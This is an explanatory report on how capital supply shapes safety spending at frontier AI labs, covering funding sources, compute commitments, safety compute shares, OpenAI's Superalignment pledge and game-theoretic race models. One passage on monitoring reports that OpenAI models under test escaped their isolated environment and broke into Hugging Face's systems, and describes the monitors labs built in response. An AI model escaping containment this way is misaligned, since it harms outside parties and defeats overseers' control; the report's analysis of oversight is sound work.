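# How the supply of capital affects safety spending and research choices at frontier AI labs

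## How frontier AI labs get their money and how much they have

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are independent companies. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, and the rocket company SpaceX has an AI unit that makes Grok. In about a decade, such labs have gone from relying on donations to carrying out some of the largest fundraisings in history.

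Labs spend most of their money on compute, the computing capacity they use to train, study and run their models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on compute to serve customers. Together, these make up 70% of the total. Epoch's figures imply shares of 57% for MiniMax and 62% for Z.ai, two Chinese labs that had to publish detailed accounts before listing their shares.

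Safety work draws on the same budget as a lab's other work. It needs researchers and compute to test and study models, and it sometimes holds back a product that could be earning money. How much a lab can raise, and on what terms, may therefore affect how much care it takes, though people disagree about whether easier funding leads to more care or less.

### What each source of money can demand

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that depended on donations. Donors have no share in the profits and no right to repayment, but they can attach conditions to their gifts or stop giving. The donations OpenAI received could not pay for the compute it wanted, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit arm that could take investors' money.

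Venture investors buy shares in a private company in a series of rounds. They want the shares to rise in value, and they often negotiate rights over the company's decisions. They cannot take back what they have paid, so the risk to a lab is that investors become less willing to fund the next round. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). In the autumn it sought another $20 billion, having already lowered its target. Investors wired $11 billion on November 6, and the total had reached $15 billion six days later, according to a CNBC report cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). In early December the round was still open and OpenAI had given investors more time, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*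 (Dina, 2026).

Some investors are also suppliers. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it sold a further $26.0 billion of stock privately to seven companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. All of them make chips or rent out computing, and much of the money they invested will return to them as sales. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, reports that Anthropic has agreed to about $161 billion of five-year leases on Google's TPU chips, arranged through Broadcom, and to another $121.3 billion of purchases from Google's cloud business. Together, those two deals are worth nearly eleven times the private sale. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes the holders of this class of stock as mainly strategic business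 partners. The stock carries no vote, but the partners get orders from Anthropic. A partner can decline to invest again at any time while the purchase contracts continue, so a lab could owe large sums to a company that had stopped funding it.

A lab inside a rich parent does not have to raise money itself, but the parent can demand anything an owner can and can change the lab's budget at the next planning round. Even Alphabet no longer pays for its AI spending entirely out of its own cash. In the third quarter of 2026, its capital spending was $51.4 billion, or 121% of the cash its businesses generated. It covered the difference by selling $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). In June it had announced an equity raise of $84.8 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles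 to $31 billion*).

Revenue from customers gives them no claim on the company, but it can disappear faster than any other kind of funding. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) found that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by use, and that many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services. Anthropic must pay much of its compute bill even if customers leave. It has been trying to move large customers onto discounted multi-year deals with a fixed minimum spend.

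Lenders and lessors expect payment on schedule, however the business is doing. A compute commitment, which is a contract that binds a lab to buy or lease computing capacity for years ahead, is much like a debt in this respect. Lenders usually cannot demand early repayment while the borrower keeps to the loan's terms, but they can refuse to renew the loan. OpenAI plans to borrow to fund its growth, even though borrowing is expensive for it because it has no rating from the major credit agencies.

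Holders of public shares can sell on any trading day. Selling takes no cash out of the company, but it lowers the share price, so each new share raises less money and is worth less as staff pay. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% in late trading after its third-quarter results, cutting its market value by over $280 billion. A listed company must also publish accounts every quarter, which is why outsiders now know far more about Anthropic's finances than about OpenAI's.

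### The sums involved in late 2026

The published figures vary in reliability. An audited figure is one that outside accountants have checked. A company-stated figure is the company's own claim, although false statements in securities filings carry legal penalties. A reported figure comes from journalists who have seen leaked documents or spoken to unnamed sources.

Anthropic's figures are the fullest, though most of the recent ones come from the company itself. By its October filing it had raised $141.1 billion, and at the end of June it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from this that the company "has spent very little money". The arithmetic is fair, but Parekh's breakdown shows that financing brought in $110.8 billion, close to four fifths of the money raised, in the first half of 2026, so Anthropic had had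 little time to spend it. Anthropic has had capital abundance, meaning the ability to raise more than its current plans need on easy terms, for only a matter of months.

Anthropic (2026) stated that its November public offering raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold shares. Together with the private sale, this brings the total the company has raised since its founding to roughly $259 billion before fees. Its revenue has grown about as fast, from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

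Anthropic has commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), which cites the amended filing of November 2. The payments are spread over as much as two decades. The company's June cash plus the November proceeds, ignoring everything spent since June, would cover a little over a quarter of the commitments. They equal about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic warns in the filing that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet them.

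OpenAI's finances are tighter, and nearly everything known about them comes from reporting. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) put its cash burn, the amount by which cash going out exceeds cash coming in, at $45 billion for 2026, about 80% above the company's earlier forecast, and at $40 billion for 2027. At the 2026 rate, the $20 billion round would last a little over five months. A July presentation projected a total shortfall of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, which investors or lenders will have to cover. According to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026), the same presentation put planned compute spending at $856 billion, up from the $600 billion OpenAI had given investors in February. OpenAI's contractual commitments are smaller than its plans. Deutscher cites a July figure of more than $665 billion,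 and Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) gives $750 billion through 2030.

SpaceX's AI unit had $16.44 billion in capital spending in the third quarter, more than twice its revenue of $7.56 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*). Part of that revenue was rent from Anthropic and Google for computing capacity (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Alphabet's quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). These cover the whole group, including Google DeepMind, so they indicate what Alphabet can afford but are little guide to the lab's own budget.

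| Company | Revenue, Q3 2026 | Operating result, Q3 2026 | Future commitments | Standing of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17.0bn | loss of $0.57bn | $895.4bn | Company-stated, unaudited (Rijo) |
| OpenAI | $10bn | loss of about $13.5bn | $750bn through 2030 | Reported (Dina; Radar Digital) |
| Alphabet, whole group | $127.6bn | profit of $40.6bn | $1.08tn | Company-stated (Gerut; Rijo) |
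| SpaceX, AI unit | $7.56bn | profit of $2.79bn for all of SpaceX | no figure | Company-stated (Gerut) |

Operating losses and cash burn are a better guide than net losses to how long a lab's money will last. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that came from revaluing notes that convert into shares. The notes became a larger liability on paper because the company had become more valuable, while its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash. Reports on OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts give two different losses. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported about $38.5 billion, while TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gives $21 billion. The two figures are probably compatible. Spending of $34 billion against revenue of $13.07 billion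 leaves an operating loss of about $21 billion, and the rest presumably comes from non-operating items, as at Anthropic.

### Rich in cash, short of compute

Labs cannot turn money into compute immediately, because building a data centre, connecting it to power and filling it with chips takes time. They therefore sign for capacity years before they need it. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was more than twelve times what it was a year earlier, and a lab growing that fast will almost certainly have ordered too little capacity.

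A lab can rent compute at short notice from whoever has spare capacity, but at a higher price. Anthropic, which did this, went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The amended filing attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches donations. According to the filing, the short-term compute cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts.

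The $5.0 billion is the total cost of that compute, and the filing's explanation doesn't specify how much of it was the premium. Even a modest premium could be as large as the entire loss. If the short-term price was 13% above the long-term one, the difference would be about $567 million, the same size as the loss.

A lab can therefore have more cash than its present output requires but no spare compute. A safety team's experiments compete with paying customers and the next training run for the same chips, and a larger budget does not add chips that quarter. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent 48 cents on compute, including research, for every dollar of revenue. If demand exceeds capacity, an hour of chip time used for a safety experiment instead of a customer therefore costs the lab, on average, more than twice its price in lost sales. That loss may matter as much to a lab with plenty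 of cash as to one with little.

The shortage may not last. The Information has also reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates, which suggests capacity is starting to catch up with demand in at least part of the market.

### Two hypotheses and three outcomes

The first hypothesis is that labs with more money take more care over safety. Safety research rarely earns anything in the quarter a lab pays for it, so a lab that is close to running out of money will be tempted to cut it, or to release a model before testing is finished. A well-funded lab can afford to hire safety researchers and wait for the tests. When Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion funding round in May, it listed safety and interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) first among the things the money would advance. This is a statement of intent, and the same sentence also listed compute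 and products.

The rival hypothesis is that money removes restraint. A lab with limited funds has to choose which models to train and when, which lets its rivals move more slowly too. Easily available capital removes that limit for all of them at once. Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing fits this view. In his reading, the core of the plan is to use AI to speed up the building of better AI, the company claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals, and it will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Under such a plan, extra capital goes first to speeding up development.

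The two views can both be right, because they tend to concern different outcomes. One outcome is the safety level, the total amount of money, staff or compute that a lab devotes to making its models safe. The second is the safety share, the fraction of all research spending or research compute that goes to safety. The third is the safety level relative to what the models can do, since a more capable model can cause more harm and may be harder to test. If *R* is the research budget, *s* the safety share and *N* the amount of safety work that models of a given capability require, then the safety level is *sR* and the third outcome is *sR*/*N*.

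Suppose a hypothetical lab has a research budget of $1 billion and spends 10% of it on safety, but its models need $200 million of safety work. The lab funds half of what is needed. It then raises enough money to increase its budget to $10 billion, and the safety share drops to 5%. Safety spending has risen fivefold, to $500 million. If the new models need $2 billion of safety work, the lab now funds a quarter of it. If they need only $600 million, the lab funds five sixths, so the new money has improved safety coverage even though the safety share has halved.

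Nobody can yet measure *N*, and more spending may not help solve some safety problems. But the third outcome bears most directly on conditional risk, which is the chance of catastrophe given that advanced AI has been built, as distinct from how soon someone builds it. A lab that publishes a growing safety budget gives evidence only about the level of its safety spending.

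## How much labs spend on safety

A lab's accounts are a poor guide to its safety spending. Epoch AI's breakdown of costs at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai has lines for staff, research compute and compute for customers, but none for safety, because safety work can fall under all three. Most available numbers come from what companies choose to publish and what their employees tell journalists.

### One week at Anthropic

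The most direct figure comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published on September 17, 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to slow down together. Anthropic proposed that labs measure how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), and how each lab divides its compute. It chose compute partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

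Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research and development compute for safety research between July 13 and July 20, 2026, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. The total excludes compute that serves customers. Anthropic did not count as safety research any work that improves both a model's abilities and its safety, or the compute that runs safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous uses of a model. The company therefore calls 6% a conservative estimate.

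Anthropic adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute it gets doesn't measure the share of effort spent on it. That is plausible, since a researcher can spend weeks studying a model that took months of chip time to train. But the share would also be low if safety teams wanted more chips and lost out to other teams, and the 6% figure is consistent with both explanations.

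IT之家 and EconoTimes agree on the 6% from this snapshot but disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 reports that safety's share of AI-driven research was about 12%, which would be twice its share of Anthropic's research overall. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead reports that AI-driven research used 12% of all research compute, which would be twice as much as safety research used. IT之家's account is fuller and appeared within a day of the announcement, so EconoTimes has probably misread the figure.

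The 6% can be roughly converted into dollars. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $770 million a week. By Epoch's figures, research took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates from one frontier lab's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. If research took between 60% and 73% of Anthropic's compute that week, 6% of it cost roughly $28 million to $34 million. At that rate, a year would cost between $1.4 billion and $1.8 billion, more than three times the $433 million Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2023. Safety spending in dollars has almost certainly risen a great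 deal, whatever has happened to its share.

One week of data cannot show whether the share is rising or falling. If a lab's safety teams use 6 of 100 units of research compute one week, and a large training run adds another 50 units the next, the safety share drops from 6% to 4% until the run ends, even though the safety teams are running the same experiments. Identifying a trend would take many months of measurements with the same definitions, and comparing labs would require all of them to count in the same way. Anthropic did the counting itself and describes its measurements as prototypes. It plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to internal data so they can monitor figures like these.

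### What counts as safety work

Much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it a better product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the lab trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Safety researchers value the method because it makes models less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes them better at following instructions, which is much of what customers pay for. A lab could reasonably count the cost as spending on safety or on product development. Tests of dangerous abilities are similarly hard to classify, because a test of how well a model breaks into computer systems is useful both to people trying to prevent break-ins and to people trying to improve the model's programming.

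One way to divide safety work is by whether a lab that cared only about sales would still pay for it. Such a lab would pay for much of the training that makes models helpful and polite, but probably much less for research on whether a future model might deceive its developers. This second kind of work matters most for the effect of funding on safety. Work that sells will get money whether capital is scarce or plentiful, but the rest depends more on slack, the resources a firm holds beyond what its present output requires.

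Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, separate capability work from safety work for a different purpose, to limit the compute that companies spend on making models more capable. Such a limit would give companies a reason to relabel capability work as safety. Westover and Sheffield therefore count doubtful cases as capability work, preferring to include a harmless activity by mistake than to miss one that speeds up AI progress. They note that the simplest definition to enforce would count everything an AI company does as capability work, but they allow exceptions, partly so that companies can put their remaining compute into safety. Anthropic also leans toward counting dual-purpose work as capability work, and a safety share calculated this way is best read as a minimum.

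A lab's reported safety share also depends on the total it is measured against. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want labs to publish regular breakdowns of their compute for an independent auditor to check. In their example, which uses invented numbers, a lab puts 64% of its compute into capability research, 4% into other research such as safety, 4% into safeguard classifiers and 19% into serving customers, with 7% idle. The lab could truthfully report its safety share as 4% of all compute or 6% of research compute. If it added the classifiers to both the safety work and the research total, it could report 11%.

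Dual-purpose work also makes the effects of a spending commitment harder to predict. Gan models a regulator who fixes a constant safety share before learning how well safety research works. In the versions Gan tests, fixing the share early does little harm if safety research only makes models safer. If the research also advances capability, some of the compute set aside for safety speeds the arrival of dangerous models, and the regulator cannot be sure how much delay or lost service a given share will cause.

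### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never got close to the promised 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, according to six people familiar with the team's work. They said the team's compute came from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control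 a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left, and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company reinstated Altman within days. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. If the five are right, more money for OpenAI would not by itself have fixed the shortage, which was at least partly due to internal politics. The team had lost the one leader with enough influence to argue for its share of compute.

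These accounts are anonymous, but six people agreeing on the main point is fairly strong evidence. The size of the shortfall is less certain. *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's summary of a New Yorker investigation, says the team received only 1% to 2% of compute.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike in a public post, saying that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They described an approach that emphasised testing models under development more and theoretical work about future models less. When US senators asked in 2024 whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, the company replied that it had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured to AI safety, over a multi-year period. Because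 the reply referred to AI safety in general, OpenAI could count other teams' work towards the total. The pledge's four years also run until July 2027, so the company still has time to claim that it has met the commitment.

The promise was vaguely worded from the start. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. Only the last reading fits an allocation of 1% or 2% in the first year.

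On any of these readings, the amount depends on the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, but its total compute has grown since then. Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. If a lab's compute grows by a factor of *g* each year and the lab promises a fraction *p* of its first-year compute every year, the promised compute in year *n* is *p*/*g*<sup>*n*−1</sup> of that year's total. The table assumes that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 equals the compute it used in the first year, and that its use then triples each year.

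| Year of the pledge | Total compute (first year = 1) | Share if OpenAI meant 20% every year | Share if OpenAI meant 5% every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 3 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 9 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 27 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| All four years | 40 | 2% | 0.5% |

On these assumptions, OpenAI could keep the promise in full by spending between 0.5% and 2% of its compute on safety over the four years. The true share could be higher if "secured" included capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, or lower because improving chips make compute grow faster than spending. A pledge of 20% of each year's compute would have required 27 times as much in the fourth year as one based on 2023 compute. When compute grows fast, a promise based on past compute takes up only a small share of later compute, and OpenAI's growth depended on its ability to raise money.

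### Monitoring costs and staff numbers

In August 2026, OpenAI published another 20% figure, this one for the compute used to monitor its models. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The new system reads the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, watches the model's internal state and alerts staff to anything suspicious. OpenAI said the system uses compute equal to about 20% of the inference compute (the compute used to run models rather than train them) that it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026).

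OpenAI's monitoring system covers all training and evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools, as well as all inference with a stronger model, Astra. OpenAI did not say what fraction of its total compute these uses make up. Monitoring would add 5% to the company's compute needs if the monitored inference were a quarter of the total, and 1% if it were a twentieth. OpenAI says the cost reflects internal research and that it will not pass the cost on to customers.

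Anthropic also monitors its agents. IT之家 reports that the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and found that its live monitoring had blocked about 0.002% of them, or on the order of 20,000. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of these reach human reviewers. Monitoring costs rise with the number of agents a lab runs, so a lab could report a rapidly growing safety budget without doing any more research on unsolved safety problems.

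Delay is a safety cost that may not appear in any budget. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks that August and put its largest planned training run on hold. The lost time could easily have cost more than the monitoring, but a total of safety teams' salaries and compute would not include it.

Staff numbers avoid some of the problems with compute, but the published ones are few and old. The Superalignment team had about 25 people when OpenAI dissolved it. Rough estimates from 2023 put the safety teams at 5 to 20 of DeepMind's 1,722 employees, 5 to 20 of OpenAI's 1,268, and 10 to 40 of Anthropic's 164. Safety researchers made up at most about 1% of staff at DeepMind and less than 2% at OpenAI, but between 6% and 24% at Anthropic. The estimates counted only people working on the dangers of advanced AI, not on problems such as privacy and disinformation.

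The same estimates put the combined cost of the safety teams at these three labs and a smaller one, Conjecture, at about $32 million a year. That figure is team size multiplied by typical pay, then doubled to cover other expenses, a rule of thumb based on the accounts of nonprofit research groups. The doubling probably allowed too little for compute. Even so, Anthropic's safety compute alone may now cost about as much in a week as all four teams did in a year.

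### How much would be enough

Bengio and co-authors called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. That is more than five times Anthropic's 6%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's is a share of research compute, while budgets also include salaries, and "ethical use" covers more than Anthropic counted. To reach a third by changing definitions alone, Anthropic would have to reclassify almost 30% of the compute it now counts as going to other research. Dual-purpose work may account for that much, but reclassifying it would be the kind of relabelling that Westover and Sheffield want to prevent.

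A lab can also reach a high safety share mainly by cutting capability research. In a second version of their illustration, Larsen and Dean cut capability research from 64% of the lab's compute to 19% and raise other research from 4% to 11%. The safety share of research compute rises from 6% to 37%, above the Bengio threshold, although the compute for safety research less than triples. The cut is deliberate, because Larsen and Dean want to slow AI development.

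Economists usually recommend spending on safety until the next dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of risk reduction. In a 2025 paper cited by Gan, the economist Charles Jones asks how much to spend on reducing AI risk. Suppose a country of 330 million people values one statistical life at $10 million, and a programme would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one in a million. The programme would save 330 lives on average, so it is worth up to $3.3 billion. A lab that paid for it would receive almost none of that benefit, so even a well-funded lab has reason to spend less than society would want. Jones ends his paper by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, should fund safety research.

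The benefit depends on how much risk a given amount of safety work removes, which nobody has measured, so Gan's model assumes values for it. In the model's baseline, a lab puts 5% of its compute into safety during the 18 months before AI surpasses top human experts. The model then considers shifting more compute from customers to safety, mostly early in that period. Customers lose services equal to about two months' worth at the period's average level. The shift reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another. Gan says these results follow from the scenario's risk judgments and are not estimates of the real probabilities. They indicate what extra safety compute could be worth if safety research works about as well as the model assumes.

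The level of safety spending and its share of the budget can diverge most when a budget grows quickly. Take again the hypothetical lab that spends 10% of a $1 billion research budget on safety, or $1 for every $9 of other research. Suppose its budget grows to $20 billion and the safety share falls to 6%. Safety spending rises twelvefold, to $1.2 billion, but other spending rises from $900 million to $18.8 billion, or about $15.7 for every safety dollar. Restoring the old ratio would mean moving another $800 million a year to safety.

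Whether this lab has become safer depends on how safety knowledge builds up. In Gan's model, the speed of safety learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, not the amount, so the lab would learn more slowly than before despite having twelve times the money. That assumption suits work that a lab has to repeat for every new model, such as testing, which grows along with everything else the lab does. It is less suited to discoveries that carry over between models. If a better way of detecting deception works on all of a lab's models, the lab pays for the discovery only once, and the larger budget makes it more likely to find one.

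## What a bigger budget does when labs are racing

A lab's rivals also affect how it divides new money between safety and everything else. Several labs want to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. A lab that moves chips from faster development to safety work gives up some of its chance of being first. Economists have modelled this choice as a race with a single winner, in which all the competitors share the danger.

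This line of work goes back to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) presents a version of their model in which each firm has a level of capability, which reflects its talent, money and other resources, and precautions slow it down. Cutting safety makes a firm more likely to win but pushes its rivals to cut safety too. How much they cut depends partly on "enmity", or how bad a firm considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. Money can make a firm safer by giving it a large enough lead to slow down and still win, but nobody's lead grows if investors fund every firm equally well.

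### Dividing a fixed budget between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays arrival. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner on average, but the effect on conditional risk depends on how many firms are racing. That effect changes sign at a critical number of firms, below which firms expect to gain from AGI and above which they expect to lose from it but race anyway.

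The effect of extra resources on safety depends on how many firms are competing. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because developers put more into safety as well as speed, according to an account of the research from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. Extra resources raise conditional risk when there are many firms.

Dziuda argues that a firm may race towards something it expects to lose from "because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hurt the firm whether or not it had taken part, so dropping out gives up the chance of winning without removing the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different method, treating AGI as an investment firms can make now or later. It identifies a "suicide region" in which firms deploy as fast as they can despite a negative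 expected return, and the region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

A small example shows why the effect of money can reverse. Its functions are simpler than the paper's and not the same, but they reproduce the results above. Suppose *n* identical labs each have a budget *R*. Lab *i* spends a fraction *a*<sub>i</sub> of its budget on speed and the rest on safety. It reaches AGI at a rate of *a*<sub>i</sub>*R* per year, and if it gets there first, the chance of catastrophe is *a*<sub>i</sub>. A lab that spends a quarter of its budget on speed thus has a conditional risk of 25%. The first lab to reach AGI wins a prize *V* if there is no catastrophe. A catastrophe costs every lab *D*, whichever lab causes it. With a discount rate of *r*, lab *i*'s expected payoff is:

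*U*<sub>i</sub> = [*a*<sub>i</sub>*R*((1 − *a*<sub>i</sub>)*V* − *a*<sub>i</sub>*D*) − Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> *a*<sub>j</sub>*R* · *a*<sub>j</sub>*D*] / (*r* + *R* Σ<sub>j</sub> *a*<sub>j</sub>)

The first term in the square brackets is the payoff the lab expects from winning the race, and the second is the loss it expects from catastrophes its rivals cause. The denominator, the discount rate plus the combined speed of all the labs, accounts for the wait.

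If a lab shifts a little more money to speed, it adds *V* − 2*a*(*V* + *D*) to the first term for each unit of extra speed. It also makes the race likely to end sooner, which costs it *U*, the value of still being in the race. The lab has no reason to change its budget when these are equal. When all labs make the same choice, that gives:

*a* = (*V* − *U*) / 2(*V* + *D*)

So a lab spends less on speed when *U*, the value of its place in the race, is higher. When AGI arrives, each lab has a one in *n* chance of being the winner, and its average payoff is (1 − *a*)*V*/*n* − *aD*. Bigger budgets bring that payoff sooner. If it is positive, *U* rises and the labs shift towards safety. If it is negative, *U* falls and the labs shift towards speed, because each becomes keener to win before a rival does. The average payoff is zero when *n* = 2 + *V*/*D*, which is the critical number in this example.

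Suppose the prize and the loss are equal, which makes the critical number three. Suppose also that the discount rate is 10% a year and that a lab that spends everything on speed takes ten years on average to reach AGI. The table shows what happens if every lab's budget grows tenfold.

| Number of labs | Each lab's average payoff from AGI | Conditional risk, original budget | Conditional risk, tenfold budget | Average wait for AGI, original budget | Average wait for AGI, tenfold budget |
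|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Positive | 23.9% | 21.4% | 21 years | 2.3 years |
| 3 | Zero | 25.0% | 25.0% | 13 years | 1.3 years |
| 6 | Negative | 27.4% | 29.1% | 6.1 years | 0.6 years |

With six labs, each lab's safety spending rises almost tenfold, but conditional risk still goes up. This can happen because risk in this example depends on the safety share. If risk depended on the safety level instead, more money would reduce conditional risk in more cases, including some with slightly more labs than the critical number, because a richer lab could buy both more safety and more speed. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on whether labs must repeat their safety work for every model or can reuse it.

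The critical number also depends on how much a lab thinks it would lose in a catastrophe. If the loss is only a tenth of the prize, the critical number rises to 12. Nearly any plausible industry would be below it, so more money would lower conditional risk. But conditional risk would be about 45% at the critical number, because labs with little to lose spend more on speed. A race can therefore be very dangerous for everyone else even when the labs expect to gain from AGI.

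### Safer AGI can also come too soon

Conditional risk doesn't account for when AGI arrives. In the two-lab example, a tenfold budget lowers conditional risk from 23.9% to 21.4%, but it also cuts the average wait for AGI from 21 years to a little over two. As a result, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years rises from 9% to 21%. Someone who cares only about whether AGI eventually goes well should welcome the larger budget, but someone who expects governments or outside researchers to make good use of a longer wait might not.

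The two quantities also affect each other if safety knowledge takes time to build up. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) extends his model of compute allocation from one lab to three competing labs. Each keeps 5% of its compute for safety and chooses how much to put into capability research. At that level, half of the safety learning needs no dedicated compute and accumulates with time. When the labs race, they put half their compute into capability research and their AI surpasses top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, this takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

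The 18 months and the 75% are again assumptions, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. But the comparison points to a weakness in models where only the split between speed and safety matters. If time itself makes AI safer, a bigger budget can raise conditional risk even if a lab keeps spending the same share of it on safety.

Gan's equations also help separate two effects of a generous capital market, which makes money cheaper and raises the value investors put on winning. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the total hazard by more than a certain hurdle. With *N* labs, the hurdle is:

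*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value. In Gan's baseline, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of that, the labs' disregard for danger to each other for 0.5, and the contest for the prize for the other 7.5.

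High valuations can speed up a race far more than cheaper capital slows it down. Cheaper capital should make a lab more patient, but halving the discount rate lowers the hurdle only to about 7.9%. If investors instead come to value the prize twice as highly, with the rest of the labs' value unchanged, the hurdle rises to about 10.8%. In Gan's calibration, a hurdle of 10.6% is already enough to make labs put the maximum 95% of compute into capability research and leave none for customers.

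### When labs buy as much compute as they want

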